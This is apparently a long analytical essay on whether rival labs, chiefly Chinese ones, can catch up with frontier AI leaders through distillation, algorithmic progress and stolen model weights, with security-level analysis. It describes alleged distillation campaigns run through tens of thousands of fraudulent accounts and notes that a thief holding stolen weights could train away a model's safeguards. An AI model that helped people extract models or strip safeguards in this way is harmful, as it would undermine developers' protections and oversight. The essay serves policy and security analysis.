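There is little evidence on broader abilities. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from larger ones, and they plausibly have several times fewer weights. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

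Epoch AI guessed in April 2026, mainly from these cases, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute several-fold but probably doesn't close it. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute effectively has almost a third. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, its lag falls from 11 months to about six. A fivefold cut would reduce the lag to a little over three months.

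A six-month lag is close to the seven months that Chinese models have averaged on Epoch AI's index, but this doesn't confirm the threefold figure. If individual labs' compute differs by only 3.5 to one, as Parrack estimates, a threefold saving would leave a lag of less than a month, and Chinese developers have been further behind than that. Either the gap in compute is larger than Parrack estimates, or distillation gives followers less than a threefold relative advantage. The second is quite possible, because leaders also distil, from their own larger models.

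Some of the catching up may also be limited to test scores. Lambert thinks the way Chinese labs approach benchmarks makes them look a bit closer than they are. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored within a few points of the best American models, but when the company released it, it acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

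### The alleged campaigns

American companies say Chinese rivals have distilled their models on a very large scale and against their terms of service. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to American lawmakers, described in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. According to the letter, operators affiliated with Alibaba used almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5.

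| Company | Exchanges, as alleged by Anthropic | Main targets, as alleged by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use on long tasks |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

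The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, collected these figures in October 2026. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges, slightly less than the sum of the four minimums. SCSP warns that the counts come from the provider and that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic says it identified the three companies in its February disclosure with high confidence, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls, which it has long supported.

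If the counts are accurate, some companies could have benefited much more than others. In February, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect at most on its next model. MiniMax's and Moonshot's would together come to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to about 20 billion, so Lambert thought that many tokens could meaningfully improve a model. On the same assumption, Alibaba's exchanges would come to between roughly 290 and 720 billion tokens. However, more data doesn't always help, because researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's answers made a student model worse.

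An investigation championed by OpenAI and Anthropic later extended the allegations to Z.ai and StepFun, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Lambert doubts that Fable 5 had any effect on Kimi K3, because the two models came out little more than a month apart. A follower can start collecting answers quickly. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But the follower then has to filter the answers, fine-tune on them and do its own reinforcement learning, and a month is very little time for all of that.

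China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the American accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* gives the statement in English. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier suspicion that it copied from OpenAI. In the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues write that the model underlying R1 learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of these pages contained answers by OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek did not deliberately include such answers in the last phase of pre-training. Their account doesn't cover what DeepSeek may have done with Claude later.

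### Whether Chinese developers depend on it

Even if every allegation is true, distillation might explain only a little of the followers' progress. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum (2026) thinks it explains a good deal, because Chinese labs have too little compute for the trial and error that discovery requires and their other advantages are not enough to make up for the shortage. Anthropic also attributes the Chinese labs' rapid advances in significant part to what they extracted from American models.

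This argument rules out other explanations too quickly. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and learn from published research, and nobody knows how much each contributes. SCSP shares Elbaum's worry but concedes that no one can tell from benchmark scores how much Chinese engineers worked out for themselves and how much their models learned from American ones.

Beren thinks an end to distillation would not hamper Chinese labs much. He argues that a stronger model's answers mainly give a student model enough initial skill for reinforcement learning to start working, and that the big gains come from the reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning worked on R1-Zero without worked examples, and China has plenty of experts who could write them if necessary.

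R1-Zero isn't quite a clean test of this, because its underlying model had learned from web pages that contained OpenAI answers. Guo and colleagues ran a cleaner test on Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released that model a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, so it could not have been trained on a reasoning model's answers. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. A model can evidently learn to reason better without a teacher model to imitate, though this small one remained far below R1.

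Distillation may also be losing importance. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning now accounts for a larger share of a model's final performance and fine-tuning for a smaller one. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers. Lambert expects a frontier model's answers to help most when a follower enters a field in which it has little experience, such as research-level physics, where American labs are far ahead.

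Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that losing access to American models would set Chinese companies back temporarily, with independent labs affected most and large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi affected less because they have rich data of their own. Ryan Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, similarly expects that ending the distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

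These writers are probably right that Chinese labs could do without American models' answers, but the answers can still be useful to them. When the lead is well under a year, a delay of two or three months would matter. If Anthropic's counts are even roughly correct, several companies put great effort into getting those answers.

American companies learn from Chinese models too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes borrowing in both directions. Fortune reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its coding agent, and that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Generating training data this way is distillation in the current, looser sense. But such borrowing does little to restore the frontier developers' lead, because a model has less to learn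 from a weaker one. American companies behind the frontier gain the most from it.

### What copying leaves out

A follower can't replace reinforcement learning with training on a stronger model's answers. Its model makes different mistakes from the stronger model, so it has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. According to Interconnects, Z.ai's GLM-5 went through pre-training and fine-tuning, then three stages of reinforcement learning, first for reasoning, then for carrying out tasks as an agent, and then for general use. The stronger model's answers help mainly before those three stages.

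The follower also can't save much compute by keeping its model small. Guo and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. They got substantial gains only with models of 32 billion weights or more. Followers therefore still need many chips to train a good student, and more to run it afterwards. Distillation can produce a smaller model that needs fewer chips to run, but the leader can distill its own models too, so the follower doesn't catch up in the number of AI workers.

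Training on a stronger model's answers also takes time. The follower can't start until it has access to the leader's model, and by the time it finishes, the leader has been working on something else for months. Elbaum puts the interval between frontier releases at four to six months, so the leader could launch its next model about when the follower finishes copying the last one.

It is less clear whether a follower that distils can ever overtake the leader. Epoch AI thinks that only original innovation gives a follower a chance of getting ahead, though catching up first makes that easier. Guo and colleagues likewise expect that advancing the frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. But students do sometimes surpass their teachers. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and much of this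 was due to distillation from Opus inside the company. A student could surpass its teacher where a program can check answers. If the teacher solves four problems in five and the developer discards the failures, the student learns only from successes.

Selecting good answers improves a student only on problems that the teacher can at least sometimes solve. To go further, the follower has to do its own research and reinforcement learning, where the leader's larger stock of chips is again an advantage. Distillation can bring a follower close enough that it needs only one good idea of its own to take the lead.

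### Keeping the model back

Leaders have several ways to make copying harder. The easiest is to hide the model's reasoning and show customers only the answer. OpenAI does this by default, and Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, probably for the same reason. According to Lambert, answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on. The drawback is that customers can no longer check how the model reached its conclusion, and outside researchers lose material that some of them had been using.

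Blocking suspicious accounts is more burdensome and has worked less well. Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at one narrow skill, shares what it finds with other companies, and has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, most of whom are presumably honest customers. Anthropic announced these measures in February. The campaign it attributes to Alibaba began two months later and was larger than the first three combined. Fedasiuk considers a ban on distillation unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

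A leader can prevent others from distilling its model by keeping it in-house, which leaves followers to learn from weaker models until it is released. According to Lawfare, Anthropic warned in its June letter that Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies reach the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview sooner. Anthropic had given that model only to selected organisations, so the campaign presumably drew on weaker Claude models and could pass on only their skills.

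Withholding a model loses the leader sales, which help to pay for the next generation of chips. According to Interconnects, no leading lab is likely to stop selling access to its models soon. Elbaum adds that even a few months of delay may make a company lose its market position and much of its talent. Elbaum therefore wants the American government to compensate companies that let the military use a new model for some months before the public can. A voluntary arrangement already gives the government access up to 30 days before release.

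Withholding a model also does little if only one company does it. Judging by their stocks of chips at the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were only about two months apart. If one withheld a model for six months, the other would probably be selling an equally good one well before then, and Chinese developers could train on its answers instead. The company that withheld its model would lose revenue and gain very little protection.

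Distillation does the most to erode the lead of companies that have to sell their best models to the public. It would do very little against a government that controlled all the leading American developers and withheld their best models. Such a government could pay for the chips out of taxes and use the models for research, espionage or war without selling them.

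## Catching up through better algorithms

The cost of training a model to identify the contents of photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). By their figures, better algorithms contributed more to the fall than better chips did. Such progress greatly benefits both the leader and a follower with few chips. Better algorithms have put older capabilities within reach of many more developers, but there is little evidence that they close the gap at the frontier.

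### What one improvement does for two budgets

Suppose the leading company can spend $1 billion on a training run and the follower $100 million. A model that can find a certain kind of software flaw costs $500 million to train, so only the leader can build it. Researchers then discover methods that make training ten times as efficient, and both companies adopt them. The model now costs $50 million to train, so the follower can build it too. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect.

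The same discovery also means that every budget buys a better model (the performance effect). The follower's $100 million now buys what used to cost $1 billion, and the leader's $1 billion buys what would have cost $10 billion. The follower has reached the leader's old position, but the leader still has ten times as much effective compute and will probably discover the next capability first.

The access effect has been large. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold in about two years. Epoch AI expects most frontier capabilities to reach models that run on a personal computer less than a year after they first appear.

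The leader keeps its advantage only where better performance is still worth having. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so larger budgets have improved them very little since. Pilz and colleagues expect followers to catch up wherever performance has a ceiling like this. But where AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading, even a tiny edge can bring most of the reward.

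Algorithmic progress that both sides share also shortens the follower's lag in months, although the leader still has ten times as much compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If physical compute grows threefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would lag by about eight months at the best guess, 15 months at the low end of the interval, and five or six months at the high end.

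### Who gains more from a new method

An algorithmic improvement shrinks the leader's proportional lead in effective compute only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If the follower's methods become six times as efficient and the leader's only three times, a tenfold lead falls to fivefold. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, that shortens the follower's lag by a little over three months. Epoch AI compares several ways of catching up and thinks that only distillation clearly favours the follower.

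A follower could also pass the test by inventing better methods than the leader and keeping them to itself. DeepSeek has invented some good methods. A running language model stores intermediate results for all the earlier text, and in a long conversation these fill the chips' memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses them. DeepSeek also developed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempted answer against other attempts at the same question. This saves the compute that older methods used to train a second model to help with the scoring.

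A shortage of chips may encourage such work. Epoch AI suggests that a company with small training runs can take more risks with unusual methods because a failed run costs it less. But most of the biggest advances have come from companies with plenty of compute. Google and OpenAI developed modern language models based on the transformer, the design nearly all of them now use, and OpenAI made the first reasoning model. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 17 methods used in DeepSeek-V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed five of them. That share may be too high because developers are more likely to cite their own work.

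There is also little sign that DeepSeek was unusually efficient overall. *Secret Sauce* estimates that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its training compute as small developers did, while the figure for OpenAI works out at about ten times. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the one for OpenAI relies on outsiders' guesses about its models. They also exclude reasoning models, at which DeepSeek may have done better.

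Leaders in compute can adopt any method a rival publishes, and they have more chips to use it on. DeepSeek, for example, published MLA and GRPO. insufferable.dev's *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (2026), an anonymous blog post, calculates that DeepSeek has cut the memory needed for a million tokens of stored text from 389 gigabytes in its first model to less than one. The post argues that Anthropic and OpenAI must have copied the methods, because in 2026 they cut their prices for reusing stored text by 60% and 80%. This is weak evidence, since competition or cheaper chips could also explain the price cuts.

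Followers can also copy the leaders, sometimes knowing only the outline of a design. That was all outsiders knew about AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, after the company showed what it could do. Within seven months, a small team of academics had nevertheless built a similar model, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it used roughly half as much training compute. Google DeepMind did not publish the details of AlphaFold 2 until the day RoseTTAFold came out.

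Reasoning models spread even faster. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to build one after OpenAI announced o1. This was partly because OpenAI's rivals learned that the approach worked, so they knew where to put their effort. But the academics fell short of AlphaFold 2, and o1 was unusually easy to reproduce. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods could make up for a tenfold difference in compute, especially since the leaders also copy the followers.

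Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, and some move from leaders to followers, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. But the leaders can pay more. Epoch AI puts the salaries of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. So job moves probably do not favour the followers overall, and may well favour the leaders. China can still train good researchers without getting these people back, since almost half of the roughly 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's R1 paper had studied only in China, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

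### Why research takes chips

Researchers usually cannot tell from theory whether a new method will work, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. A developer with more chips can run more tests at once and run larger ones.

The gap in experiment compute is even larger than the gap in final training runs. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research and development compute other than the final training of its released models. Over a comparable year, MiniMax spent about $110 million and Z.ai about $190 million, so OpenAI spent between 24 and 41 times as much. MiniMax's larger share for final training may be due to its Hailuo video models, since without them the share would be at least 12%, close to Z.ai's.

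Barnett, by contrast, concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries much. Barnett estimated the computation and hardware used for experiments in the papers that introduced 36 of the methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The original transformer paper used a single machine with eight chips. A limit of eight H100s per developer would have ruled out only about half of the methods.

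The computation behind new methods has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the quarter of methods that needed almost none. If hardware needs also keep growing, the typical new method in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s. China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so its larger companies could still develop such methods.

Barnett counts only the experiments that appear in papers about successful methods. This leaves out the failures and the later tests that showed which methods still worked in large models, which together probably make up much of what companies spend. A follower therefore has enough compute to invent almost any one method, but not to test as many candidates as the leader can. Published results help close this gap because the follower can learn from them which candidates to try.

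### Methods that work better at scale

Some methods save a larger share of the compute when training a large model than a small one. Even if everyone can use such a method, the developer with the most chips gains the most from it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) argues that most of the progress in training language models between 2012 and 2023 came from such methods.

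*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated from records of past models that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient over that period. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, swapped its components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models.

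They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the kind of model that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformers' advantage grew with scale, and extending the trend to the large models of 2023 gave an estimated 352-fold gain from switching to transformers.

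Developers also learned to balance the size of a model against the amount of text they trained it on. Getting this balance wrong reduces training efficiency only slightly in small models but more in large ones, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it brought another 3.7-fold gain. Including smaller improvements, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold for the large models of 2023, and perhaps 20-fold for models trained with about a millionth as much compute.

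These figures depend on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the largest models the trend was applied to, and those with LSTMs stopped even earlier. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributed about a fifth of the total gain (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute to it 72% of the gain they measured. Epoch AI also thinks that better training data explains much of the progress. Capabilities had recently improved during a year when training compute grew little, and it is hard to explain that improvement by methods that need scale.

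If Gundlach and colleagues are right, algorithms will help a follower less than the usual estimates suggest. A hundredfold gain over 11 years is only about 1.5-fold a year. If the follower's physical compute also grows threefold a year, its effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and it takes 18 months to make up a tenfold disadvantage. The measured lags are much shorter, so followers must either gain a lot from things these experiments largely leave out, such as distillation and reinforcement learning, or be less short of chips than the ratio implies.

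Scale also affects who discovers such methods. A new method might look mediocre, or even harmful, in every test a follower has enough compute to run, yet greatly improve a model 1,000 times the size. The leader is more likely to notice the improvement because it can run larger tests.

### Diminishing returns

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, although all three also worked on *On the Origin*. They argue that each increase in compute improves a model less than the one before, so the leader's extra spending eventually makes very little difference.

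Their argument starts from the error a language model makes when it predicts text, which falls with compute roughly as

error = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

where C is effective training compute. The 1.7 is error that no model can avoid, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson imagine a leader and a follower who both start with $1,000. Each year, better chips give both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as productive. The leader also increases its spending 3.6-fold a year, while the follower goes on spending $1,000. Their formula then gives the following results, with the unavoidable error left out.

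| Years | Leader's spending as a multiple of the follower's | Follower's error | Leader's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap in error is widest after a little over three years. By the tenth year it has more than halved, even though the leader spends 340,000 times as much as the follower. A real follower that increased its own spending would do better than this one.

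However, the follower falls further behind in time every year. After ten years, it has only as much effective compute as the leader had a little after year five. Its error still gets closer to the leader's, so whether the gap in error or the gap in time matters depends on how useful the last small reductions in error are.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also assume that algorithms improve equally fast for a developer spending $1,000 and one spending hundreds of millions. *On the Origin* undermines that assumption. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a sequel from the same research group, argues that the long-run result still holds, because a method that favours scale has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending. Such a method can widen the gap for years before the gap starts to close.

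The more important disagreement is over how to measure an advantage. Fogelson and colleagues prove that if a measure has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing, provided the follower's effective compute keeps growing exponentially. On a measure without a maximum, the gap can persist or grow. Suppose the follower's model makes a mistake in one step out of 100, the leader's in one out of 200, and any mistake ruins the task. On ten-step tasks, the follower succeeds 90% of the time and the leader 95%, a small difference. But the longest task the follower can complete half the time has 69 steps, while the leader's has 138.

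Both absolute performance and performance relative to opponents matter for power. An AI that can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure may do most of the possible harm once it is good enough, and followers will reach that level. In a contest with an active opponent, the better system can keep winning even when both are very good. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, but that doesn't help its owner against a stronger chess program. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of a cyberattack's speed and ability to adapt to defenders. A decisive strategic advantage is an advantage over opponents, so convergence on ordinary tests is only weak evidence against one.

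Evidence since 2025 gives little support to the idea that compute has stopped mattering at the frontier. *Secret Sauce* compares Llama 2, the best model in its data for the year to September 2023, with GPT-4.5, the best by early 2025. The score on MMLU-Pro rose from 30% to 85%. Greater training compute alone could account for more than the whole rise, because GPT-4.5 used its compute rather inefficiently, which cancelled out some of the gain. Overall, compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This is consistent with rivals not having caught up with the leader yet, but it can't rule out that they will later.

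The gap between American and Chinese models has widened and narrowed without a clear trend, as would also happen if both sides' compute grew at about the same rate. The case for diminishing returns is strongest over decades and for fixed tasks. Diminishing returns would help a follower little in the next few years, when a leader might try to use its advantage.

### Keeping methods secret

A leader can try to benefit more than its followers from an improvement by keeping it secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training methods when it released the model in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that, apart from leaks and independent rediscovery, new frontier methods now spread mainly when employees change companies.

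If unpublished methods double the productivity of a leader's compute, they double its effective lead, which adds about 3.3 months to the follower's lag at the same 12-fold growth. To keep those extra months, the leader has to stay a factor of two ahead in methods, which means finding new secrets about as fast as the old ones get out. The rapid copying of o1 suggests that some important secrets get out within months.

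Kyle Dotterrer, an American army captain, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that the ideas behind AI spread too freely for anyone to hoard them. The number of new AI papers on the main preprint server rose from roughly 12,500 in 2021 to nearly 45,000 in 2025. Dotterrer's examples include the transformer and other methods that their inventors published, so they are weak evidence of how long a company could keep a method secret. If he is right, chips matter more, because a follower cannot make up for a shortage of them with algorithms that the leader also has. Dotterrer himself concludes that the advantage shifts to compute, skilled people and how quickly an organisation puts AI to use.

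Some know-how is hard to pass on even without secrecy. *Secret Sauce* finds that models from the same developer differ greatly in efficiency. After allowing for release date, a model near the top of the range gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one near the bottom. Part of this gap may come from specialisation, since some developers tune small models for particular tasks. But if developers often can't repeat their own best results, a rival who hires one of their researchers or reads one of their papers will probably struggle to repeat them too.

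A leader loses little by keeping its methods secret while others publish, because it can still read their papers. If the followers also stopped publishing, the leader would lose a source of new methods. Some followers have begun to hold back. Alibaba, for example, still releases most of its models openly but keeps its best ones closed. If DeepSeek had kept its memory-saving methods to itself, American companies would have had to use their own compute for experiments to find something as good.

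## Stolen and openly released model weights

A follower that gets the leader's weights has the leader's model, without having to imitate its answers or rediscover the methods behind it. Someone can steal the weights for the follower, or a developer can publish them. Theft is the greater threat to the second premise, because a thief can take models that the leader has never released. But stealing weights doesn't give the follower more chips, and a stolen model goes out of date quickly when progress is fast.

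### What a thief gets

Reproducing a frontier model takes training compute, data and many improvements in method. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A thief who has the weights avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture (the plan of the calculations that use the weights) and chips to run it. Many employees know the architecture, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights file. RAND estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the money spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

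A thief can also do things with the model that a paying customer can't. The thief can train away the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor or cut off the thief's use. The thief can read the model's full reasoning and the probability of every possible next word, which both make distillation easier, and can continue training the model from where the developer stopped.

Model weights contain no record of how the developer trained them. They don't reveal the data, the order of the training stages or the experiments that failed, so a thief who wanted to learn how to make the next model would have to steal that knowledge separately. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that such know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. This makes it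 harder for companies to guard than weights, but a spy is also unlikely to get all of it at once. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (October 2026) reported that security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service its staff use, through flaws in other companies' software. A spy with the same access might have learned a good deal about Anthropic's methods without stealing the weights.

### The same model with a tenth of the chips

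Suppose the leader and the thief have the same weights, but the leader has enough chips to run a million copies of the model at once and the thief can run only 100,000. Searching all widely used software for flaws might take one copy 100 million hours. If the work divides evenly, the leader finishes in 100 hours, or about four days, and the thief finishes in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The leader could use the weeks in between to repair its own software or attack the thief's.

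Breaking into one company's network takes far fewer copies of the model than either side can run. If 200 copies can do it in 100 hours, the leader and the thief finish at the same time. The leader could run 5,000 such teams at once and the thief only 500, but if only 50 networks are worth attacking, both can attack them all. In tasks like this, theft removes nearly all of the leader's advantage. Writing instructions for making a weapon might take only one copy.

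Research falls in between. If Parrack's assumption about how compute speeds up research still holds when the leader has ten times the thief's compute, the leader's research would be a little over three times as fast, even though both had equally good AI researchers.

After a theft, the second premise therefore fails for the quality of the AI, but not for its quantity. A leader would immediately lose an advantage that depended on a cyberweapon nobody else had, but would keep most of an advantage that depended on a huge AI workforce.

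### How long one theft helps

A follower that steals the leader's best model has an equally good model on the day of the theft, but the leader then pulls ahead again. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute would normally trail by 11 months. It would use the stolen model for those 11 months, until its own work produced one as good. Another theft before then would close the gap again.

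| Time between thefts | Gap just before the next theft | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| No thefts | – | 11 months |
| 24 months | 11 months | 8.5 months |
| 12 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 weeks |

A rival that stole every new model would keep the gap in quality near zero, however many chips the leader had. The table leaves out the time the rival needs to copy the file and get the model running, which makes theft less useful, and any help the stolen model gives the rival's own research, which makes theft more useful.

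A single theft is worth less when progress is fast. If effective compute grew only fourfold a year, the stolen model would stay ahead of the thief's own work for 20 months instead of 11. If it grew 12-fold every three months, the stolen model would stay ahead for less than three months. A thief that took three months to get it running would gain nothing, because its own model would already be as good. (Kokotajlo's case that a short lead can be decisive likewise depends on leaks being slow compared with progress.)

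When the leader trains a better model, the thief falls further behind but can still do everything the stolen model allows. If that model can break into power stations, the thief keeps that ability until the stations' owners fix their software, which can take years.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Chinese spies steal the leading American model early in 2027. Its developer has a better one about a month later. In the scenario, China steals both finished weights and algorithmic secrets, yet remains three to six months behind through 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* attributes this lag mainly to compute. It forecasts that the Chinese project will have about 10% of the world's AI compute and the leading American project 15–20%.

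That explanation seems incomplete. At 12-fold annual growth, a compute lead of 1.5 or 2 to 1 amounts to only two or three months, even without theft. Something else must keep China three to six months behind in the scenario, most likely the American AI speeding up American research.

### How well companies protect their weights

Most discussions of weight security start from the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the report, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can stop criminal gangs. Level 4 is meant to withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5 is meant to withstand their top-priority operations. Those top-priority operations may use expertise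 years ahead of anything public, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from May 2026.

Large model files are harder to steal over a network. Frontier models take up terabytes, and if a company limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, a two-terabyte file takes six months to transfer. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a copy out of the building. Companies that sell access to a model also have to keep it online, often in data centres that belong to someone else.

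Anthropic has been fairly open about which attackers it does not expect to stop. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced measures to protect the weights against non-state attackers. It also narrowed its security standard that month. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while Anthropic explained that the new one excluded all insiders who were sophisticated or working for a state.

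Anthropic's position had changed little by the time of its August 2026 risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a cybersecurity blog, state hackers who combine previously unknown flaws are still outside the scope of its security protections. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, including itself, can stop them yet. It also expects theft to become more tempting as it checks customers more strictly and makes it harder for rivals to copy its models' answers (distillation). A leader that prevents distillation may therefore face more attempts to steal its weights.

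Outside reviewers have reached a similar conclusion. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report from December 4, 2026 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. The objection could matter for the exact level, but it matters less for whether a determined state could steal the weights, since Anthropic's own report doesn't say that the company could stop one.

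By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. These were a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, each apparently leaked by someone who had been allowed to use it.

The incident that Anthropic has confirmed for 2026 was less serious. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They never had the weights, and Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Fortune (2026), was not surprised, because thousands of people at the roughly 40 authorized companies probably had access too. Anthropic could end this kind of access by disabling a key, but that would not stop someone who had stolen the weights from running the model.

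If no state is known to have stolen a current frontier model, that is only weak evidence that none has, because a thief would want to keep the theft secret. The alleged distillation campaigns are slightly better evidence that companies, at least, don't have stolen weights. Alibaba would have had little need for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude if it already had Claude's weights. But an intelligence agency could have the weights and not share them with companies.

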